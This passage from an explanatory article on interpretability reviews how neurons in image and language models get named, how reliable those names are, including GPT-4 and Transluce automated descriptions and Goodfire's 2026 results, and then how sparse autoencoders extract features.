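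coverage = (strong pictures that fit + weak pictures that don't fit) / all pictures in both sets

Coverage was above 0.96 for every name, but a wrong name can also score that high. If 10 of 1,000 pictures are in the strong set, a category that fits none of the 1,000 scores 0.99. The name "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but its neuron didn't fire on any of the new pictures of those objects that the researchers downloaded.

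The second test, on pictures from Google Images, was much harder to pass. Of the 50 neurons that fired at all in the original pictures, 20 passed. The "crosswalk" neuron fired on 89% of crosswalk pictures and 29% of the others. The "building" neuron also fired on 89% of building pictures, but on 72% of the others.

Because false firings were common, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) attached an error margin to each neuron's name. The margin is the share of pictures without the concept that still activate the neuron above a chosen level. For the "buffet" neuron, 12.4% of other pictures activated it above a fifth of its maximum. The paper concludes that a detection at that level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

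That conclusion rests on confusing the false-firing rate with precision. If 1% of pictures show a buffet, about 92% of the neuron's detections are wrong even if it detects every buffet. The margin also didn't hold on a second set of pictures, where 25.8% of those without a buffet activated the neuron. For most other concepts shown, the false-firing rate was lower on the second set.

Requiring several neurons to fire together worked better than relying on one. One "skyscraper" neuron fired on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of other pictures, while three such neurons fired together on 95% and 29%. We would expect this if the concept is represented by a direction across several neurons rather than by a single neuron.

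### The cat, sentiment and Spider-Man neurons

The evidence for the most famous named neurons varies widely. Le and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. They found a neuron that responded to cat faces, and the image they synthesized to maximize its activation looked like a cat face. The neuron classified about 75% of test pictures correctly as cat or not cat, while answering "no cat" every time would have scored about 65%. The 75% figure is for the best neuron at its best threshold, and it does not separate false alarms from missed cats. They did not test the name by intervening on the neuron.

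In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on one of the model's 4,096 units classified about 92% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative, almost as many as a classifier that used all the units. Since the test had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, both precision and recall must have been fairly high. Fixing the unit at a high or low value also made the model write positive or negative reviews. This intervention supports calling the unit a sentiment neuron, but it did not test whether the model needed the unit.

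Goh and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their best-known example is a Spider-Man neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the superhero and the written word "spider". Feucht and Bau describe the evidence as a combination of synthesized pictures and top-activating examples, which bears on precision at the neuron's highest activations. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues also labelled about 650 pictures from across its range of activations. These labels show how precision changes with activation, but they don't measure recall. Goh and colleagues also made CLIP misclassify objects by attaching written words to them. This changed the input rather than a particular neuron, so it doesn't show how the Spider-Man neuron affects the output.

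Feucht and Bau note that such neurons are less surprising in CLIP than in an ordinary classifier, because CLIP learns to match pictures with captions. A photograph, a drawing and a printed name can all go with the same caption.

### How inspection misleads

A list of top-activating examples covers only a small part of a neuron's behaviour. Gale and colleagues found an AlexNet neuron for which 59 of the top 60 pictures showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures in the test, and the neuron didn't fire at all on 72 of the 1,241. Lowering the activation threshold to the best compromise between hits and false alarms included far more of the monarchs, but by the researchers' count over 99% of the pictures above that threshold showed something else. The neuron probably responds to some pattern that is common in monarchs and also occurs elsewhere. In newer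 language models, a list of the highest values also misses strongly negative activations, such as those of the "John" neuron in Llama.

Searching many neurons also makes it more likely that one will match a concept by chance. Suppose a researcher has 100 labelled texts, half of them French, and every neuron in the smallest GPT-2 fires at random on half of all texts. A typical neuron would match the labels on about 50 texts, but the best of the 36,864 would probably match about 70. On 100 new texts, that same neuron would match only about 50. The search in Network Dissection is even larger, since 512 filters and 1,197 concepts give over 600,000 possible pairs. Testing the best match on new data can expose a chance result, but not an error caused by a gap in both datasets, such as too few section titles.

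The name a neuron gets also depends on the text or pictures used to test it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ran sentences from four sources through BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and examined the numbers in its final summary of each sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values for number 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing name.

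To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sets were top-activating or random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random ones. But each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions produced patterns about as often as single neurons did, at 82%.

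Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest several causes. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together there, so the sentences furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents what they share. Unusual sentences also recur. In the Quora data, the most distant 1% accounted for 48% of all top activations. And some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

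The study calls these numbers neurons, but no nonlinearity acts on them individually, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The rotation test on image filters gave the opposite result. But the apparent meaning of true neurons can also depend on the data used to examine them. Gurnee and colleagues found one that seemed to detect a two-word phrase in their labelled data. In a broader sample of 300 million tokens, it fired on many unrelated phrases. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

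Drawing the examples from several sources reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that promote a particular next token, with each neuron's top examples coming from at least two parts of a varied corpus. The paper didn't study how the neurons behave at lower activations.

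## Descriptions written by language models, and how many neurons they fit

A person needs a few minutes to study one neuron's top-activating examples and write a description, and even a small language model has tens of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, the company's strongest model at the time, to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They also used GPT-4 to score the descriptions, because there were too many to check by hand.

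### Explain, simulate and score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method, which has three steps for each neuron:

1. Explain. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts of text and pick out the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly. GPT-4 reads these excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description such as "days of the week".
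2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives the description and ten excerpts without activations. Five contain some of the neuron's strongest firings and five are random. GPT-4 predicts the activation on every token.
3. Score. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the true ones.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Suppose a neuron's true activations on five tokens are 8, 9, 0, 0 and 4, and the simulator predicts 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.92, even though the simulator missed one of the three firings. A description can therefore score well by getting the strongest firings right.

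Bills and colleagues also tried a score based on the network's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, ran the rest of GPT-2 XL as usual, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. Then they did the same with the neuron fixed at its average value.

ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with average activation)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the constant scores 0. The researchers mostly used the correlation instead, because it takes much less computation and agreed reasonably well with this test.

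The scores were low, averaging 0.151 according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). More than 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting" when it announced the project. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4's descriptions improved when the researchers had it think of counterexamples and revise its first attempt.

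A neuron may score low because it has no short description, because GPT-4 overlooked a good one, or because the simulator applied a good one badly. To test whether neurons were the problem, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated. In one layer, this raised the average score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for directions. The comparison favours the directions, however, because only they were adjusted to fit their descriptions.

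### Testing the most confident descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the best-scoring descriptions were accurate. They sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

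On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit its description, and 50% of its firings were on words that fit. The first figure is the neuron's recall and the second is its precision, if we treat the neuron as a detector. Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. The F1 score is 0.56 either way. The "days of the week" neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

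Huang and colleagues use an invented case to show how such errors can escape the simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five excerpts with the strongest firings all contain "2000", so the description gets them right. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

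So a description that is half wrong gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. Huang's test would reveal the mistake because about half of the words that fit the description would be "2001".

The test may be too harsh in counting any positive activation as a firing, however weak, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest firings. Some of the firings that didn't fit may have been too weak to matter. But this doesn't explain why neurons failed to fire on a third of the words they were supposed to detect. Users also couldn't find the good descriptions by looking for even higher scores, since the correlation between GPT-4's score and F1 was −0.1 among these 300 neurons.

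Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons in the way their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as representing the year, they would record its activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation in place of the real one. If the neuron does represent the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the model's behaviour this way.

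They therefore swapped many neurons at once. They chose four common concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which together covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's descriptions, and gave GPT-2 XL tasks such as changing a verb's tense or naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by GPT-4's description scores, by how closely the activations followed the concept in the test text, and at random. On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen by GPT-4's scores had about as much effect as swapping random ones. For numbers, the neurons chosen by GPT-4's scores had more effect than random ones, but far less than those that followed the concept closely. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So GPT-2 XL has groups of neurons that carry these concepts, but GPT-4's descriptions did not identify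 them well.

Part of the difficulty is vague wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a description says that a neuron detects "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on "pasta". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better, though it would be harder to read.

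### Trained describers

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved the descriptions by training models to write them. They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because these neurons can take strongly negative values, the researchers collected examples and produced descriptions separately for positive and negative activations. One neuron's most positive activations occur on mentions of the east, such as "east coast", and its most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

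Choi and colleagues highlighted the tokens with high activations instead of printing a number next to every token, which made the excerpts easier for the describing model to use. The model then wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each sign of each neuron's activation. A simulator, which they had trained to predict activations from descriptions, scored the candidates on 20 top-activating and 5 random excerpts, and the highest-scoring one went into the database. Selection matters because candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron, an untrained describer produced "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The describing model used for the database had been trained on descriptions selected earlier in this way. The whole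 project cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

To compare the results with human work, one of the researchers described 100 random neurons, writing about three descriptions for each, and could revise them after seeing the simulator's score. On fresh excerpts, the machine's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. But the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the machine's, which may have raised their scores. With an untrained simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The machine still led slightly, though it had 25 attempts at each neuron. Changing only the simulator lowered the scores of the same descriptions by more than a third, so a simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the description.

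These scores are far above the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, but the model, the text and the simulator were all different. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that four fifths of their test excerpts were top-activating ones, so the scores provide little evidence of how a neuron behaves when it fires weakly. They also found "bible" neurons that fired on text with no connection to the Bible. Those firings would count against the description in Huang's test, which Choi and colleagues did not run on their database.

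The describing model can also run experiments. MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks, can look up a neuron's top pictures, generate new ones, and edit a picture to see how the activation changes. It uses the results to plan its next experiment. Atkinson and Feucht report that on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. Experiments can separate two things that always occur together in the top-activating examples, which the examples alone cannot do.

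### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description of a neuron may be vague because the neuron does several things. A language model that has to cover both "because of" and a list of place names in one phrase will tend to write something like "words in formal text". *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each neuron as many descriptions as it seems to need.

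Liu and colleagues' system first writes a long description of every pattern it finds in the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. It then splits this description into single conditions and groups those with similar meanings. For each group, it takes one condition as a draft description, scores how well the draft predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text, and rewrites it using the scores so far. The scores improve little after about five rounds. For each model, the table gives the range of averages across the four layers they tested.

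| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting helped in every layer. The number of descriptions is harder to interpret, because the system counts groups of phrases in its own first draft, which it writes to be as inclusive as possible. A count of five for a typical neuron in Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't show that the neuron has five unrelated meanings. For example, "causes of events" and "the word 'because'" could end up in different groups. A stricter grouping rule would give more descriptions for the same neuron, and a looser one would give fewer.

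### From 1.7% to 90%

The share of neurons that a single name fits similarly depends on what counts as one thing. In 2023, it seemed that hardly any neurons could be named. By the most generous measure in the OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. In an Anthropic study that year of a small one-layer language model, a person rated neurons on a 14-point scale. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

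Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures in his October 2026 essay and gives a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts poles, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

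The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. The first comes from automatic scores for descriptions of neurons in a 2019 model. The second is a judgement, made with better tools on a much newer model, about whether the things a pole responds to belong together. Counting poles instead of whole neurons also raises the second figure. If a neuron's two poles were independent of each other, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those could still have a different job at each.

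Cammarata says the number depends on the threshold, because each pole covers more when a researcher includes weaker activations. A "Titanic" neuron activates most strongly for the ship and more weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. A "Trump" neuron activates weakly for his associates and red campaign hats. Cammarata thinks that including weak activations mostly adds related things, not arbitrary ones. In small samples of strong activations, he estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures. The result also depends on whether the threshold is a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's highest activation, and on choices such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two.

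He also has a theory, which he calls recursive generalization, of why the things a neuron detects are related even when they look unconnected. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic, but each step was a small extension of the one before. If most mixtures arise this way, the theory would help people understand how networks learn, but it helps less with naming neurons. A neuron that fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself" still needs a description that includes both, because neither predicts the other.

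### Tests on a mixture-of-experts model

In November 2026 Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to the essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small groups of neurons called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token, and the others do nothing. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

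To test how many neurons matter for each token, Tigges and colleagues first kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations contribute so little, a name that describes only a neuron's strong activations may describe most of what the neuron does.

Tigges and colleagues then looked at what the strong firings have in common. Besides comparing the texts, they traced which earlier neurons had driven each firing and which later neurons it affected, and grouped firings with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the effect. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

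AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers then tested. Given a description, a judge model could tell random text from passages in which the neuron fired, with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The remaining test resembles the ablation score that OpenAI found too compute-intensive to use widely. The researchers damaged the model's predictions by removing a neuron, then put back activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If only 80% of the damage could be repaired, for instance, the descriptions would have repaired 58% of the total. This is still much better evidence than a correlation, because only firings that affect the output count toward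 the score.

The 95% figure comes from an easier test than Huang's. Random text rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject, so a vague description such as "American states" might be enough to recognize the passages that activate a Colorado neuron. Huang's test also includes the near misses. Precision would also be lower in ordinary text, where the neuron rarely fires. If the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, and the neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages, it would fire strongly in only 16% of the passages that the judge selects.

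### Replies to the Goodfire results

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity, the share of neurons that a model can do without, in a single model. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use every neuron for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

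In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
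| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the smallest of these models needed about 14,000 neurons to predict one token well, so a person following a prediction neuron by neuron would have a lot to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a particular behaviour, instead of a whole prediction, takes far fewer neurons.

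The Goodfire figure also leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. By inneratom-ai's count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included, rather than 7.8%. The two percentages imply that the shared expert has about 500 neurons in each layer, so the model kept roughly 820 of 4,600. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit. That is more than the 7.8% in the paper, but less than any figure the study reports for Gemma 3.

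Routing can also make neurons in a mixture-of-experts model look more selective than they are. A neuron looks selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so if the router sends mostly numbers, every neuron in that expert will look like a number neuron. When inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups in two such models with groups from an ordinary clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, because its router depends much less on which token it receives, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

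Neither result contradicts Cammarata's 90%. Sparsity measures how many neurons a model needs at once, and a neuron could have one clear function even in a model that needs all of them. The study of labels that would test the 90% directly is still to come.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a separate objection about the choice of text. People want to interpret networks largely to predict how they will behave in unfamiliar situations, testingthewaters points out, so the post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues found some reason for concern in BERT, where the apparent meaning of the final-layer numbers changed from one collection of text to another. A neuron might have one function in web pages and another in a prompt designed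 to confuse the model.

### Naming a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap instead start from a neuron's output, the fixed vector v that it adds to the residual stream. If v has a clear meaning, the neuron's name doesn't depend on a sample of text that happens to activate it. Their "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires for both a password cracker and a Gospel.

Geva and colleagues' dot product of v with a token's vector e shows only the direct effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap use a newer tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which estimates what later layers do with the vector as well. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) sets out how to build one for a given layer:

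1. Run the model on a text and pick a token.
2. Work out how a very small change to each number in the residual stream at that layer and token would change each number in the final residual stream, both at that token and at later ones. The answers form a table of slopes, called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average these matrices over many tokens and many texts. The average, J, is the lens for that layer.

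The lens then estimates how strongly the neuron promotes a token as

e · (J v)

As *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes, the older method is the special case in which J changes nothing. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, v is (1, 0), and the vector e for "John" is (0, 2). The dot product e · v is 0, so the older method would find no connection between the neuron and "John". Now suppose that later layers usually respond to an increase of 1 in the first number by adding 0.5 to the second. Then J v is (1, 0.5) and e · (J v) is 1, so the neuron does promote "John", with the help of later layers.

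*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains that the J-lens is calculated from the network's own slopes, whereas some other lenses learn from examples how to translate a layer into predictions. The J-lens is still an approximation, because the slopes describe very small changes and a strongly firing neuron makes a large one. Averaging the slopes over many texts can also hide what happens in any particular text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens contribute very noisy slopes that spoil the average. They fit a separate matrix to each cluster of similar activations and learned how much weight to give each one, which mostly meant discarding the bad clusters. The resulting lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

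For the "John" neuron, the lens finds a name that is missing from the description in Transluce's database. Choi and colleagues' method looks for what the activating texts have in common, and questions about password crackers and questions about Gospels share little except the answer, "John". They described both signs of every neuron, so the omission is not simply a result of ignoring negative values. The sign does matter for reading the output. This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the reverse of v promotes "John".

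Cammarata describes a similar problem with his "Titanic" neuron. Some of its firings seemed unrelated to the ship, but many of them came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it used only the text before each firing.

### One output in unrelated contexts

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with many neurons firing on unrelated things, because a neuron can fire in unrelated contexts and add the same thing in all of them, as the "John" neuron does.

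Conversely, a neuron that fires only on French could have an output vector that promotes both wine and football. Its top-activating examples would all share one concept, but it would add two every time it fired. Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that such mixtures are rare. A neuron can also add different concepts at different times by changing sign, as the neuron for the two American coasts may do. This differs from adding two concepts at once, and it is one reason to name the poles separately.

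Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This matters for output-side names because many later layers read the same residual stream. If an output that meant "John" in layer 10 meant something else in layer 20, a single name for it would be misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and uses neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models.

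The 1% figure is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it covers only one way a name can fail, which is when a neuron adds two unrelated concepts. It therefore doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a correct name. A neuron might also add something that matches no word. The lens can express a vector's meaning only through single tokens, so a concept such as "password cracking" may appear only as several related words.

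Tokens can also make a neuron look simpler than it is. If a neuron is named for the output "John", the name identifies only a word, not whether the model's text is about the password cracker or the Gospel writer. Finding that out also requires looking at the input side, including the contexts in which the neuron fires and the other neurons that fire with it.

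## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

If a network spreads a concept over many neurons, no description of a single neuron will capture it. Researchers must look for directions instead, but a layer has infinitely many, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary. The sum of a few of these directions should approximate the first network's activations on any given token.

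In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first tried the more direct solution of training language models in which very few neurons fire at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers explain why with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's token correctly but must guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations doesn't create the same pressure.

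### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one place, such as a layer's neurons or the residual stream. Each token gives one vector, x.
2. Shuffle the vectors, so that tokens from the same text don't arrive together.
3. Encode each vector as a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero.
4. Rebuild the vector by adding up the directions of the active features.
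5. Adjust the SAE's weights to make the rebuilt vector more accurate and to keep few features active.

Training repeats the last three steps over billions of vectors. The language model's own weights don't change. In the basic version, the activation of feature i is

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

and the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

The encoder consists of the weights w_i and the constants b_i, which determine when each feature fires. The vector d_i is the feature's decoder direction, which usually has length 1, and c is a constant vector. A feature therefore has the same form as a transformer neuron, with input weights, a nonlinearity and an output vector. The number of features, called the dictionary size, can be hundreds of times the number of entries in x.

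Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a weight, λ, which the researcher chooses. Neither term depends on a concept or a label.

### Two neurons and three concepts

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, A, B and C, along directions 120 degrees apart:

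d_A = (1, 0)

d_B = (−0.5, 0.87)

d_C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The SAE has three features. Their encoder weights equal these directions, and the constants are zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. When only A is present, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the SAE recovers A exactly.

| Concepts present | Activations x | Features A, B, C | Rebuilt x̂ |
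|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When A and B are both present at strength 1, each loses 0.5 because of the other, so the SAE recovers both at half strength. Doubling the encoder weights would fix this, but a concept that appears alone would then be recovered at twice its true strength. If the two concepts are unequal, the SAE can miss the weaker one. With A at 1 and B at 0.4, feature A's activation is 0.8, while feature B gets 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero.

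When all three concepts are present, they cancel out, and the SAE reconstructs its input perfectly without detecting any of them. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the features match the concepts.

The cancellation also shows why the method depends on sparsity. Adding the same amount of all three concepts leaves x unchanged, so strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same activations as 2, 2 and 1. We can't tell from the vector alone which strengths are right. If concepts rarely occur together, the combination with the fewest active concepts is the better guess. The L1 penalty favours that combination because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 5. Suppose each concept is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. Then 95% of the vectors with any concept present contain just one, and the SAE recovers it exactly. If each concept is present half the time, the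 share falls to 43%.

A slower method that searches through possible combinations could do better on pairs. It would find A and B at full strength, because only one combination of at most two concepts produces (0.5, 0.87). Bricken and colleagues avoided such methods, partly because they might recover information that the language model can't use. The model's layers also have to work with weighted sums and simple nonlinearities.

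The example is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the encoder started with the right directions. A real SAE has to learn them from the activations, and the number of concepts isn't known in advance.

### Ways to keep few features active

The L1 penalty makes activations too small, even when the SAE has found the right direction for a concept. This effect is called shrinkage. If only A is present at strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the best activation is therefore 0.9. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. To prevent this, designers either fix the lengths at 1 or multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

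TopK removes the L1 penalty. The SAE keeps the k largest feature activations for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. To test whether this prevents shrinkage, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, held the set of active features fixed and searched for the activation values that best reconstructed x. These values were higher on average than the encoder's in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs.

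However, TopK uses the same number of features for a full stop as for a word that carries a lot of meaning. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and an average of 50 features each, the SAE keeps the 50,000 largest activations in the batch, so one token might use 20 features and another 90. BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than TopK in both models they tested.

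*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which also let the number of active features vary. Each feature has its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. With a threshold of 0.3, a value of 0.8 stays at 0.8 and a value of 0.25 becomes zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active features (L0), so it doesn't push active features toward smaller values. Because this count changes in jumps, it gives training no slope to follow, so the method uses an approximate slope near each threshold.

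Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls, address a different problem. As a dictionary grows, it tends to replace a broad feature such as "punctuation mark" with narrow ones such as "comma", or to leave gaps in the broad feature where a narrow one has taken over. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose several sizes, such as the first 100 features, the first 300 and all 1,000, and add up the reconstruction errors:

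L = ‖x − x̂₁₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₀₀₀‖²

Here x̂₁₀₀ is the vector rebuilt from the first 100 features alone. Because this reconstruction can't use the remaining features, the first 100 tend to represent broad concepts and leave the details to later ones. This slightly increases the reconstruction error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the features can still be redundant or hard to interpret.

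### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

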